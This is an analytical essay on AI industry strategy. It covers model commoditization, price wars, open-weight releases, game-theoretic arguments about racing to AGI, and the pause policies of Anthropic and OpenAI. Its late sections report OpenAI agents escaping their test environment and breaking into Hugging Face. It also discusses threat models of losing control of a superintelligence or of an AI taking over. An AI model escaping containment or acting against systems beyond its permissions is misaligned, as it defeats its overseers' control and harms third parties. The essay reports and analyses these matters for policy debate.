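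There is very little evidence that expecting a government takeover has changed how fast any company works. Companies have sought government contracts, shown officials their models early and discussed public stakes, but each of these also makes sense for a company that only wants customers and fewer political enemies. When Anthropic softened its main safety commitment in February, on the same day as the Pentagon's threat, it was still worried about other companies getting ahead. It explained that one company's promises wouldn't survive if its rivals had no such limits.

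## How companies act when they expect AI models to become commodities

Some executives don't expect anyone to win the race to AGI. They think several AI models will soon be good enough for most work, so customers will choose the cheapest and nobody will make much money from the models themselves. They expect most of the profit to go to companies that own something harder to copy, such as customers, private data, chips or data centers. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in March 2025 that "the models are getting commoditized," as quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of "a small number of AI systems"*.

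A company that expects AI models to become commodities has little reason to build the best model a few months before its competitors. It can let them pay for the hardest research, then buy or copy the results.

### Good enough for most work

Some large customers already act as if Nadella was right. In January 2026 the dating app Tinder expected to spend about $1 million on AI that year, but by July it was spending at a rate of $10 million a year. Its chief technology officer, Vinay Kuruvila, thinks today's frontier models are capable enough for about 90% of Tinder's tasks, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026). Tinder has begun sending some user requests to open-weight models instead. The telephone company AT&T runs about 40% of its AI work on open models and wants to reach 70% within a year.

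Other customers split their work between models by difficulty. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, tries the Chinese model GLM-5.2 first and passes the hard problems to Claude Fable 5, according to 金融界's *开源模型逼AI巨头打补贴战，OpenAI和Anthropic高估值承压* (2026). The same article reports that Pylon, a customer-service company, got about $1.6 million of free AI use from one supplier, which wouldn't need to be so generous if its customers found it hard to leave.

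AI model prices fell sharply in September 2026. xAI released Grok 4.7 and promoted it as good value for money. *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) reports that new models from other companies wiped out much of its price advantage within 24 hours. OpenAI halved the price of two of its models for its top business customers, and Anthropic said Claude Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5. In *Patience on AI*, the analyst Patience (2026) argues that open-weight models can hold down everyone's prices without winning much of the market, as long as customers are able to switch.

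Falling prices don't prove that models are becoming commodities. Developers' costs are falling too, and Mills cites research by Citadel Securities that found customers spend more on AI in total as it gets cheaper. PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) argues that a lead on benchmarks fades within about a year, but that customers who have built Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, into their own systems can't easily remove it. If so, Anthropic could keep its customers and profits even if its models became commodities.

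### Making the other half cheap

A company can push down the price of AI models instead of waiting for it to fall. This helps if the company sells a complement to models, meaning a product people use together with them, as they use fuel with cars. When one complement gets cheaper, customers have more left to spend on the other. Javaid Sofi explains in the online publication ProMarket how Microsoft used this strategy to make computers cheaper while selling its operating system, MS-DOS. Microsoft licensed MS-DOS to every computer maker that wanted it. The makers sold nearly identical machines and undercut each other, while Microsoft kept its price.

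The same strategy could work with AI. Suppose a business will pay up to $100 to have AI do a certain job. The job needs a model and some computing power, and the computing power costs a cloud company $30 to supply. If only one model can do the job and its developer charges $60, the cloud company can charge at most $40, for a profit of $10. If two other developers then release equally good models and competition pushes the price of a model down to $5, the cloud company can charge up to $95, for a profit of $65.

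The cloud company gains $55 per job from cheap models, so it might be willing to develop one and give it away. Its model would only have to be good enough to stop anyone else from charging $60.

But this works only if the cloud company has few competitors. If ten others offered the same computing power, they would bid its price down toward $30 and the customer would keep the savings. According to Sofi, Amazon has about 28% of the cloud market, Microsoft 21% and Google 14%, and moving a mature system from one to another can mean rebuilding much of it. So even if models become commodities, the industry could still end up with a few very powerful companies.

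Chipmakers can use the same strategy. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* says Nvidia can afford to offer strong open models at a low price because it mainly wants to sell more chips.

### Microsoft, Amazon and Apple

When American technology shares fell sharply in January 2025 because of DeepSeek's cheap model, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was pleased. He expected DeepSeek's advances to spread to every AI platform and thought lower prices would lead people to write more AI applications, according to Fortune (2025). A few months later, Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran Microsoft's AI division, told CNBC that Microsoft's strategy was to play "a very tight second" and that models three to six months behind the frontier were cheaper to build.

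Microsoft also sells other companies' models through Foundry, an online catalog of more than 11,000 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, had revenue of more than $75 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Sofi, while one estimate puts revenue from its AI assistant, Copilot, at $2 billion to $4 billion a year. Microsoft would rather have cheap models running on Azure than expensive ones running elsewhere.

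In June 2026 Nadella advised every company to keep its data, its tests and its record of what worked separate from any one model, so that it could switch models without losing what it had learned. Sofi notes that companies that follow this advice may become more dependent on the cloud services that store all of this. Nadella had also become less confident and now worried about "a few models that eat everything they see". The Decoder suggests that models may have been turning into commodities more slowly than he had hoped.

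Amazon has made a similar bet. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, has argued that no single model will suit every customer, just as no single database did. Amazon sells its own models alongside other companies', and it and Google are Anthropic's two largest backers, according to The State of AI's *Anthropic Just Filed to Go Public* (2026). Amazon would therefore own part of the winner if Anthropic won, and could still rent out computers if no company did.

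Apple has been the most willing to let other companies lead. In January 2026 it announced that its next generation of models would be based on Google's Gemini, so it doesn't need to build a frontier model itself. Models could become another part that Apple buys, and Apple has done very well from other people's parts and labor before. A World Intellectual Property Organization study cited by Sofi found that Apple captured 42% of the price of an iPhone 7, while Chinese labor captured about 1%.

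Free models may even help Apple sell computers. In October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertised that the model could run on Apple's Mac Studios. The model is free to download, but running it this way requires expensive Macs.

### Mistral and the Chinese developers

Mistral and DeepSeek have no large older business to protect. Mistral released its first model in September 2023 by posting a download link, under a license that let anyone use it commercially. It has since kept some of its larger models closed, and it earns money by helping companies run AI the way they want.

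DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese news site 36Kr in July 2024 that a closed model gives its developer an advantage only until others catch up. He saw more lasting value in his team's experience, and thought that publishing models would earn respect and attract talented people. DeepSeek had set off a price war in China that spring by charging very little for its V2 model, and larger companies, including Alibaba, cut their prices. Alibaba also publishes many models and sells cloud computing, so it gains from cheap models in the same way as Microsoft.

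But Liang also says that DeepSeek's goal is AGI. Low prices and open weights are therefore poor evidence that a company sees AI as an ordinary business. A developer might expect AGI to change everything and still publish its models, because it needs to build a reputation first.

### Comparing what the companies do

If expecting AI models to become commodities made companies calmer, their spending should show it. The figures below are only a rough guide because they cover different periods and include some spending unrelated to AI. The estimate for Microsoft comes from IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future*, and the one for SpaceX comes from Kitson (2026), *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate*. The others come from what the companies have told investors.

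| Company | Spending | What would still earn money if models became cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About $895 billion committed over several years | Tools built around its models |
| Amazon | About $200 billion planned in 2026 | Cloud computing, online shopping |
| Microsoft | About $190 billion expected in 2026 | Cloud computing, office software |
| Meta | At least $115 billion planned in 2026 | Advertising |
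| SpaceX | $74 billion planned for new data centers | Renting out computing power, rockets, satellite internet |
| Apple | About $13 billion in the year to September 2025 | Phones and computers |

Apart from Apple, the companies that expect AI models to become commodities also spend enormous amounts, but they would have more left if they were wrong about which model people want. Microsoft can rent its data centers to almost anyone, while Anthropic's contracts pay off only if enough people keep choosing Claude.

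Much of this spending also supports the companies that are racing. Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google both supply Anthropic with computing power. A cloud company can make money from all the companies in the race even if it doesn't expect any of them to win.

The companies differ more in how willing they are to follow a rival than in how they price their models. Apple licenses a rival's model, and Microsoft was for a time content to be a few months behind, but Anthropic's business plan depends on getting AI to build better AI before the company falls behind. Both groups cut prices in September, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Google belongs to both groups. It builds frontier models, but Patience reports that its new Gemini agent chooses between Gemini and Claude for each job.

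Whether a company releases its models openly seems to depend mostly on its market position. Developers that are behind, or that sell something else, give models away more readily than those that make their money selling access to the best one. Companies that expect models to become commodities show little sign of being more careful about what they release. Anthropic, which sees the stakes as enormous, let only selected organizations use Claude Mythos Preview.

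The companies in this comparison differ in more than their beliefs. Microsoft and Amazon already owned huge cloud businesses, and would probably have built data centers whatever their leaders thought about AGI. A company that is behind also has a motive to believe that being ahead doesn't matter, so its position could explain both what it believes and what it does.

### Companies that changed course

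A company that changes its mind about whether AI models will become commodities is a better test of how that belief affects behavior, because its size and older businesses stay roughly the same. Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX have each changed course.

Zuckerberg used to argue for spreading AI as widely as possible. In January 2025, he described a theory he liked: "It's only God if only one company or government controls it" (quoted in Pillay, *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*). That summer he set up a lab to build superintelligence and wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it published.

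Meta still gives models away, but no longer its best one. It released Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing the weights. In October it released Muse Wonder, a closed model that Patience counts as Meta's first at the frontier. Three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which Meta admits is less capable, according to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an 816B-Parameter Open-Weight Model With 1M-Token Context* (2026). Patience points out that Meta has no cloud business or corporate sales force to sell Muse Wonder, and that its free model will be good enough for many potential buyers.

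Microsoft set up its own superintelligence team in November 2025, a month after a new deal with OpenAI freed it to pursue AGI alone. It may have been content with second place before then partly because the old contract left it little choice. By June 2026 it had announced seven models of its own, though The Decoder thought they still lagged behind the competition. While it tries to reach the frontier, Microsoft continues to sell other companies' models, and Nadella still advises customers to use "the right model for each task", ITPro reports.

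Musk, by contrast, is renting computing power to other AI companies. SpaceX's deal with Anthropic, at $1.25 billion a month, runs from May 2026 through May 2029, and either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to the prospectus that Willison (2026) quotes. Anthropic could pay up to $84.5 billion, according to its own filing, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). Kitson, citing The New York Times, reports that by November Anthropic was paying about $3.1 billion a month and Google about $800 million. In the quarter covered by The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, SpaceX's AI business had an operating loss of $2.469 billion, less than Anthropic now pays in a month.

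SpaceX started renting out computers because of its own difficulties, not because Musk had decided that models were commodities. Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company had filled Colossus 1, its first large data center, with several kinds of chips that worked badly together, and had struggled to connect it to its other sites. Musk at first called the rental short-term and said SpaceX might take the computers back. By then xAI was in trouble. 虎嗅网's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026) reports that the team doing the main training of its models had shrunk from more than 20 people to fewer than five in a year, and that xAI had trained a programming model on Claude's answers.

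Over the following months, the rental business became the main one. Kitson writes that Musk pressed his engineers to watch revenue per chip instead of benchmark scores, and that SpaceX disbanded the team behind its image generator. The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm* reports that SpaceX also held talks with Microsoft about renting capacity to it. Musk briefly renamed his AI engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026).

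That name suggests Musk thinks xAI is losing, but he could still believe there is something to win. SpaceX has kept working on Grok and plans huge new data centers in Texas and Arizona. The 90-day clause would also let SpaceX take its chips back if xAI found a way to catch up, though that would help little if Anthropic used those chips to start an intelligence explosion that took less than 90 days.

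SpaceX's change of course hasn't slowed the race much either. If one competitor gives up and rents its computers to a stronger one, fewer companies remain at the front, but together they still have just as many chips to use.

### Whether expecting commodities is safer

The belief that AI models will become commodities weakens the reason to be first. If a rival can copy any model within a few months, second place is worth nearly as much as first, and neither company has a reason to skip its tests. A follower can also wait to see what goes wrong with the leader's model before building a similar one.

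But companies also hurry in ordinary markets. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former OpenAI board member, told Pillay that AI teams have several times had to "cut corners and skip steps in order to beat a competitor to launch day". A launch date matters a good deal if a company can lose its price advantage in 24 hours.

Fast copying could push the leading companies to release models faster. Suppose a developer's newest model earns $1 billion a month more than cheaper models until someone copies it. If copying takes a year, the developer can keep that extra income by releasing one new model a year. If copying takes three months, it has to release four a year and has a quarter of the time to test each one. A developer might decide that this isn't worth the effort and become a follower, but that would be much harder for one with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing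 contracts.

Thin profits are also bad for safety research. Suppose a developer sells $100 worth of AI, spends $85 on computing power and staff and $5 on safety research, and keeps $10. If a price war cuts its prices by 10% without increasing the amount it sells, its profit falls to zero. Dropping the safety research would restore $5 of profit, and customers probably wouldn't notice for a long time. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was only 11% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Patience. Higher sales may make up for lower prices, as Citadel's research suggests, but a company can't know that when it sets its safety budget. A monopolist could afford much more safety research, but it wouldn't face reputational pressure from competitors to do any.

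The most serious danger comes from open release, because nobody can take a published model back. Anthropic could switch off Claude Fable 5 for everyone when the government restricted it in June, but Z.ai couldn't do that with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that is also good at hacking. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei writes that it is very difficult to put safeguards on an open model or monitor how people use it. He still calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and says Anthropic has never wanted to ban them.

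Amodei was replying to an open letter of July 2026 in which Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models. The companies wrote it after the Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to matching the best American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). They argued that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. He worries that an attacker with a capable enough model could quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defense would take years even if everything went well.

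Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain if customers or officials became more suspicious of open ones. Microsoft and Nvidia gain from cheap models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes how OpenAI had been warning policymakers about powerful open models only days before it signed. OpenAI could warn about a danger and oppose a ban without contradicting itself, and Amodei says he does both.

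The two beliefs also lead to different kinds of mistakes. A company that wrongly believes the first to reach AGI will win may waste a lot of money and take needless risks, but it can stop once it sees the error. If a company publishes a model while wrongly expecting AI to stay an ordinary product, and the model turns out to be dangerous, it can only warn people about it.

A company that expects AI models to become commodities doesn't have to take the risk of publishing an open model. Apple can license a closed model, and Microsoft can sell closed models from several suppliers and let them compete on price. For developers that want to publish their models, Amodei proposes mandatory safety tests before release, which would apply to open and closed models alike. He admits that the tests would only work if they were global, so China would have to take part.

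## Whether a decisive prize would justify racing

Suppose the companies that expect AI models to become commodities are wrong, and whoever builds AGI first will win for good. Racing might still be a mistake if it is likely enough to ruin the prize or kill the winner.

### The case for racing

The argument for racing has four premises:

1. It will soon be possible to build AGI.
2. Whoever builds it first will have a decisive advantage over everyone else.
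3. If a careful and well-meaning group doesn't build it first, a worse one will.
4. The winner will be able to control what it builds.

If all four are true, the careful group should hurry, even if it has to take some risks. In Aschenbrenner's version, the careful group is the United States and the worse one is China. The founders of OpenAI reasoned similarly about Google.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing but also set out the arguments for it. AGI that did what people wanted could cure diseases and make everyone richer, so every year of delay could postpone those benefits. Slower AI progress could also slow safety research, because researchers may soon need capable models both to study and to help with their work.

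Racers don't have to believe that AGI is safe. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, which could kill everyone. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one instead and then either lose control of it or gain the power to dominate the United States. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad will build the superintelligence, because building it carries the lower risk.

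The answer can change if extinction is worse than defeat. Suppose China would also have a 10% chance of losing control. Holding back then means a 2% chance of extinction and an 18% chance of Chinese domination, while building means a 10% chance of extinction. Building is better only if extinction is less than 2.25 times as bad as domination. The physicist Arthur Compton thought extinction was far worse. Discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

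### How the prize makes the race more dangerous

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would be decisive. For that to be true, they argue, progress would have to be sudden, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress or step in before it went too far. The AI would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, since a country that could still destroy American cities wouldn't be at America's mercy.

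A nuclear power that saw this coming would have a strong reason to stop it, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centers. Katzke and Futerman find three ways the United States might avoid such an attack, but none of them justifies racing. China might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing either. The United States might hide its project, but huge data centers and the electricity they use are hard to hide. Or China might expect to win, in which case the race would be so close that neither side would have time for safety.

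Spying creates a similar problem. The United States gains no lead by racing if China can steal its model, but China has more reason to attack if it can't.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a rival would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another over an apparently harmless computing project. But leaders might risk an attack if they could see an intelligence explosion under way. They might also misjudge who was ahead, because nobody can count AI capabilities the way spies count missiles.

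A decisive prize also makes losing control of the AI both worse and more likely. An AI that could defeat every army in the world could defeat the army of the country that built it. If it became that powerful in a few months, the methods that had controlled earlier versions might fail before anyone had found new ones. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is, but anyone who expects a sudden leap in AI capability to bring a huge prize should also expect it to bring these dangers.

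Even a superintelligence that obeyed orders would give enormous power to the few people who controlled it. They could use that power against their own country, and a coup would be much easier. The United States might therefore lose its own democracy by racing to protect it from China.

This last danger, the concentration of power, gives citizens a stronger reason to oppose racing than it gives rulers. Katzke and Futerman assume that states mainly want to survive, but a leader who expected to hold that power might welcome it.

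### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner would address the danger of losing control by using part of a large lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would wait and the winning government would care about safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

The plan also requires a large lead, but people usually justify racing by saying that the lead is small. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a decisive advantage may itself require a very large lead. In their example, AI at capability level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29.

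Racing also leaves less time for safety research at each stage. Suppose AI normally takes a year to get from one level to the next, and racing cuts this to six months. Researchers then have half as long to study each model, and to use it in their work, before a more dangerous one replaces it. Much of their research also consists of tests that show when a model has become too dangerous to develop further, and these are of little use if the company won't stop.

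Racers can answer that safety research has often depended on progress in AI. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives two examples in *An Alien Mind* (2026). One is training a model on people's judgments of its answers, which was essential to the first AI assistants. The other is looking for signs of trouble in the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, which became possible only when models began to reason that way. These examples illustrate why researchers need capable models, but they don't show that researchers need them sooner.

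Pachocki considers defense the strongest argument for speed. People may need very capable AI to secure computer systems and protect themselves from other AI. This is a good reason for careful developers not to fall far behind attackers, but it doesn't require them to reach AGI first. Pachocki also warns against using defense as an excuse for recklessness.

Even completely successful technical safety research could still leave other dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, and only one is an AI taking over because it has the wrong goals. The owner of an obedient AGI could misuse it, or a frightened rival could start a war. Rapid changes could pile up until society broke down. Competition could lead people to hand over one decision after another to AI systems that worked as intended, until nobody could take those decisions back. Preventing these catastrophes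 requires laws and negotiations, which take time however good the AI is.

### How much trust restraint needs

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarize their argument in four versions of the same game between two countries. The table shows what one country gets in each case. The numbers only rank the outcomes.

| | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
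| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the lead is decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the first two rows, racing is better whatever the other country does, so the dangers of a race alone wouldn't make a selfish country hold back. In the third row, racing is never worse than holding back. A country would prefer to hold back only in the last row, and only if its rival did too. The argument therefore depends heavily on the benefits of cooperation, such as joint safety research and agreed limits, which are hard to estimate because countries have barely tried cooperating.

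The last row describes a coordination game, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. Taken literally, its numbers mean that a country should hold back if it sees more than a one in three chance that its rival will. If we assume the lead is decisive and put the payoff for racing alone back at 4, that chance must be more than even. Katzke and Futerman use more extreme payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a race and 0 for holding back alone, so a chance of just over one in nine is enough. The worse people think a race would be compared with mutual restraint, the less they need to trust each other to avoid one.

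US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sees no such chance. He said in September 2026 that "we can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause", Curi and colleagues reported. If he is right and the United States alone holds back, it gets the worst result in every row. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race too. They don't say whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race regardless.

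Katzke and Futerman think countries could check on each other well enough, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centers and would look different from ordinary commercial AI. The second claim looks weaker than it did when they wrote it in December 2024, because companies now hope to reach superintelligence by improving the kinds of models they already sell. Satellite photos of a data center can't show whether its computers are serving customers or training a successor model. Rendall and colleagues also expect better algorithms to let people eventually build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so an agreement might only delay superintelligence.

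These critics are not entirely independent of each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote the paper with Rendall, and Dung also contributed to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

### From countries to companies

Most of this debate is about the United States and China, and some of it doesn't apply to companies. For example, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proposal for countries to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that gets close to superintelligence. A company that tried this would be committing a crime.

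The danger of losing control applies just as much to companies, and theft may be a bigger problem for them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate AI companies' computer security at two or three on a scale of one to five, where five would keep out the most capable governments. If a company races to build AGI to keep it away from China, China might steal it anyway.

A company also has a harder time claiming that a worse group would otherwise win. Democracies and dictatorships differ a great deal, but the leading American companies obey the same laws and hire each other's staff. Suppose a careful company thinks it would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster with AGI, while its rival would have a 20% chance. If it stays out, the risk is 20%. If it competes and has an even chance of winning, the risk falls to 15%. But if competing makes both companies hurry, and this adds six percentage points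 to each one's risk, the overall risk is 21%, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out. Amodei's "race to the top" would instead lower each company's risk.

A government can make competing companies all slow down at once. Rendall and colleagues note that regulation can sometimes stop competitors from cutting corners, but that this is much harder between countries. A company that truly wanted restraint but didn't trust its rivals could therefore ask for a law requiring it.

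### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause if it couldn't make its next models safe enough. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 24, 2026). It explained that if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

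Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing protections, including those against helping people make biological weapons, but protection against theft by governments is now only a recommendation for the industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, says Anthropic will adopt stronger measures if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. The company has promised much less if it is in a close race against careless rivals.

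The old promise was weaker than it sounded. A footnote in the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, and the second version also allowed this when a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without similar protections. Williams and Freund think many people believed the promise was binding, and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought the company had broken its word.

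Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to prefer it to the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept the promise, it could have paused and fallen behind, or used the exception, which would have given it a reason to pretend that its models added little risk. They also welcome Anthropic's new reports on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. But they point out that a real pause would have shown governments that Anthropic was serious and might have led them to act. Eleven other companies have policies like Anthropic's, and some may now weaken theirs.

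Anthropic's argument for carrying on is the best one racers have, because one company's restraint may do little if others continue. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". But any company can use this argument, and Anthropic's competitors could make it about Anthropic.

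### OpenAI pauses anyway

That summer, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" to its research. New monitoring also added about 20% to the computing power that the monitored work required.

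Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In February, Anthropic had warned about one company pausing while another continued, and now Anthropic was the one continuing. OpenAI didn't lose much by pausing for two weeks. On September 3 it released GPT-6 Astra, which took first place on Epoch AI's index. The pause was a much smaller sacrifice than the one Anthropic had refused to promise, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in stopping its agents from hacking anyone else. Still, a company can evidently pause alone for a short time without dropping out of the race.

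Three days after the release, Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. Lehane then called for mandatory national rules and for international standards on when development should slow or stop, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). Later that month OpenAI paused again after another agent escaped.

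Pachocki also wrote that OpenAI was directing its research toward recursive self-improvement, because he believed it was "the only way to remain at the frontier". He added that he didn't think the research community as a whole should greatly speed up. So he considers it right for OpenAI to move faster as long as others keep going, even though he thinks it would be wrong for everyone to do so.

### Waiting for the others

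Anthropic has taken much the same position. In February it refused to promise that it would pause alone, in June it said it would join a pause if other leading laboratories did, and in September Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as making most of that plan conditional on the rest of the industry too. All of this is consistent with believing that the lead is valuable, because a company that believes this will hurry if it expects its rivals to, but may prefer to stop if it expects them to stop as well.

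Katzke and Futerman argue that a believable promise to hold back if the other side does can be enough to start cooperation. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they want joint restraint, but these statements may not give either company enough assurance. Neither can easily check what the other is training, and each could wait indefinitely for the other to hold back first.

People inside the companies also disagree about whom to trust. Coxon left Anthropic saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Hubinger shares his fears and puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, but he stayed and wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best.
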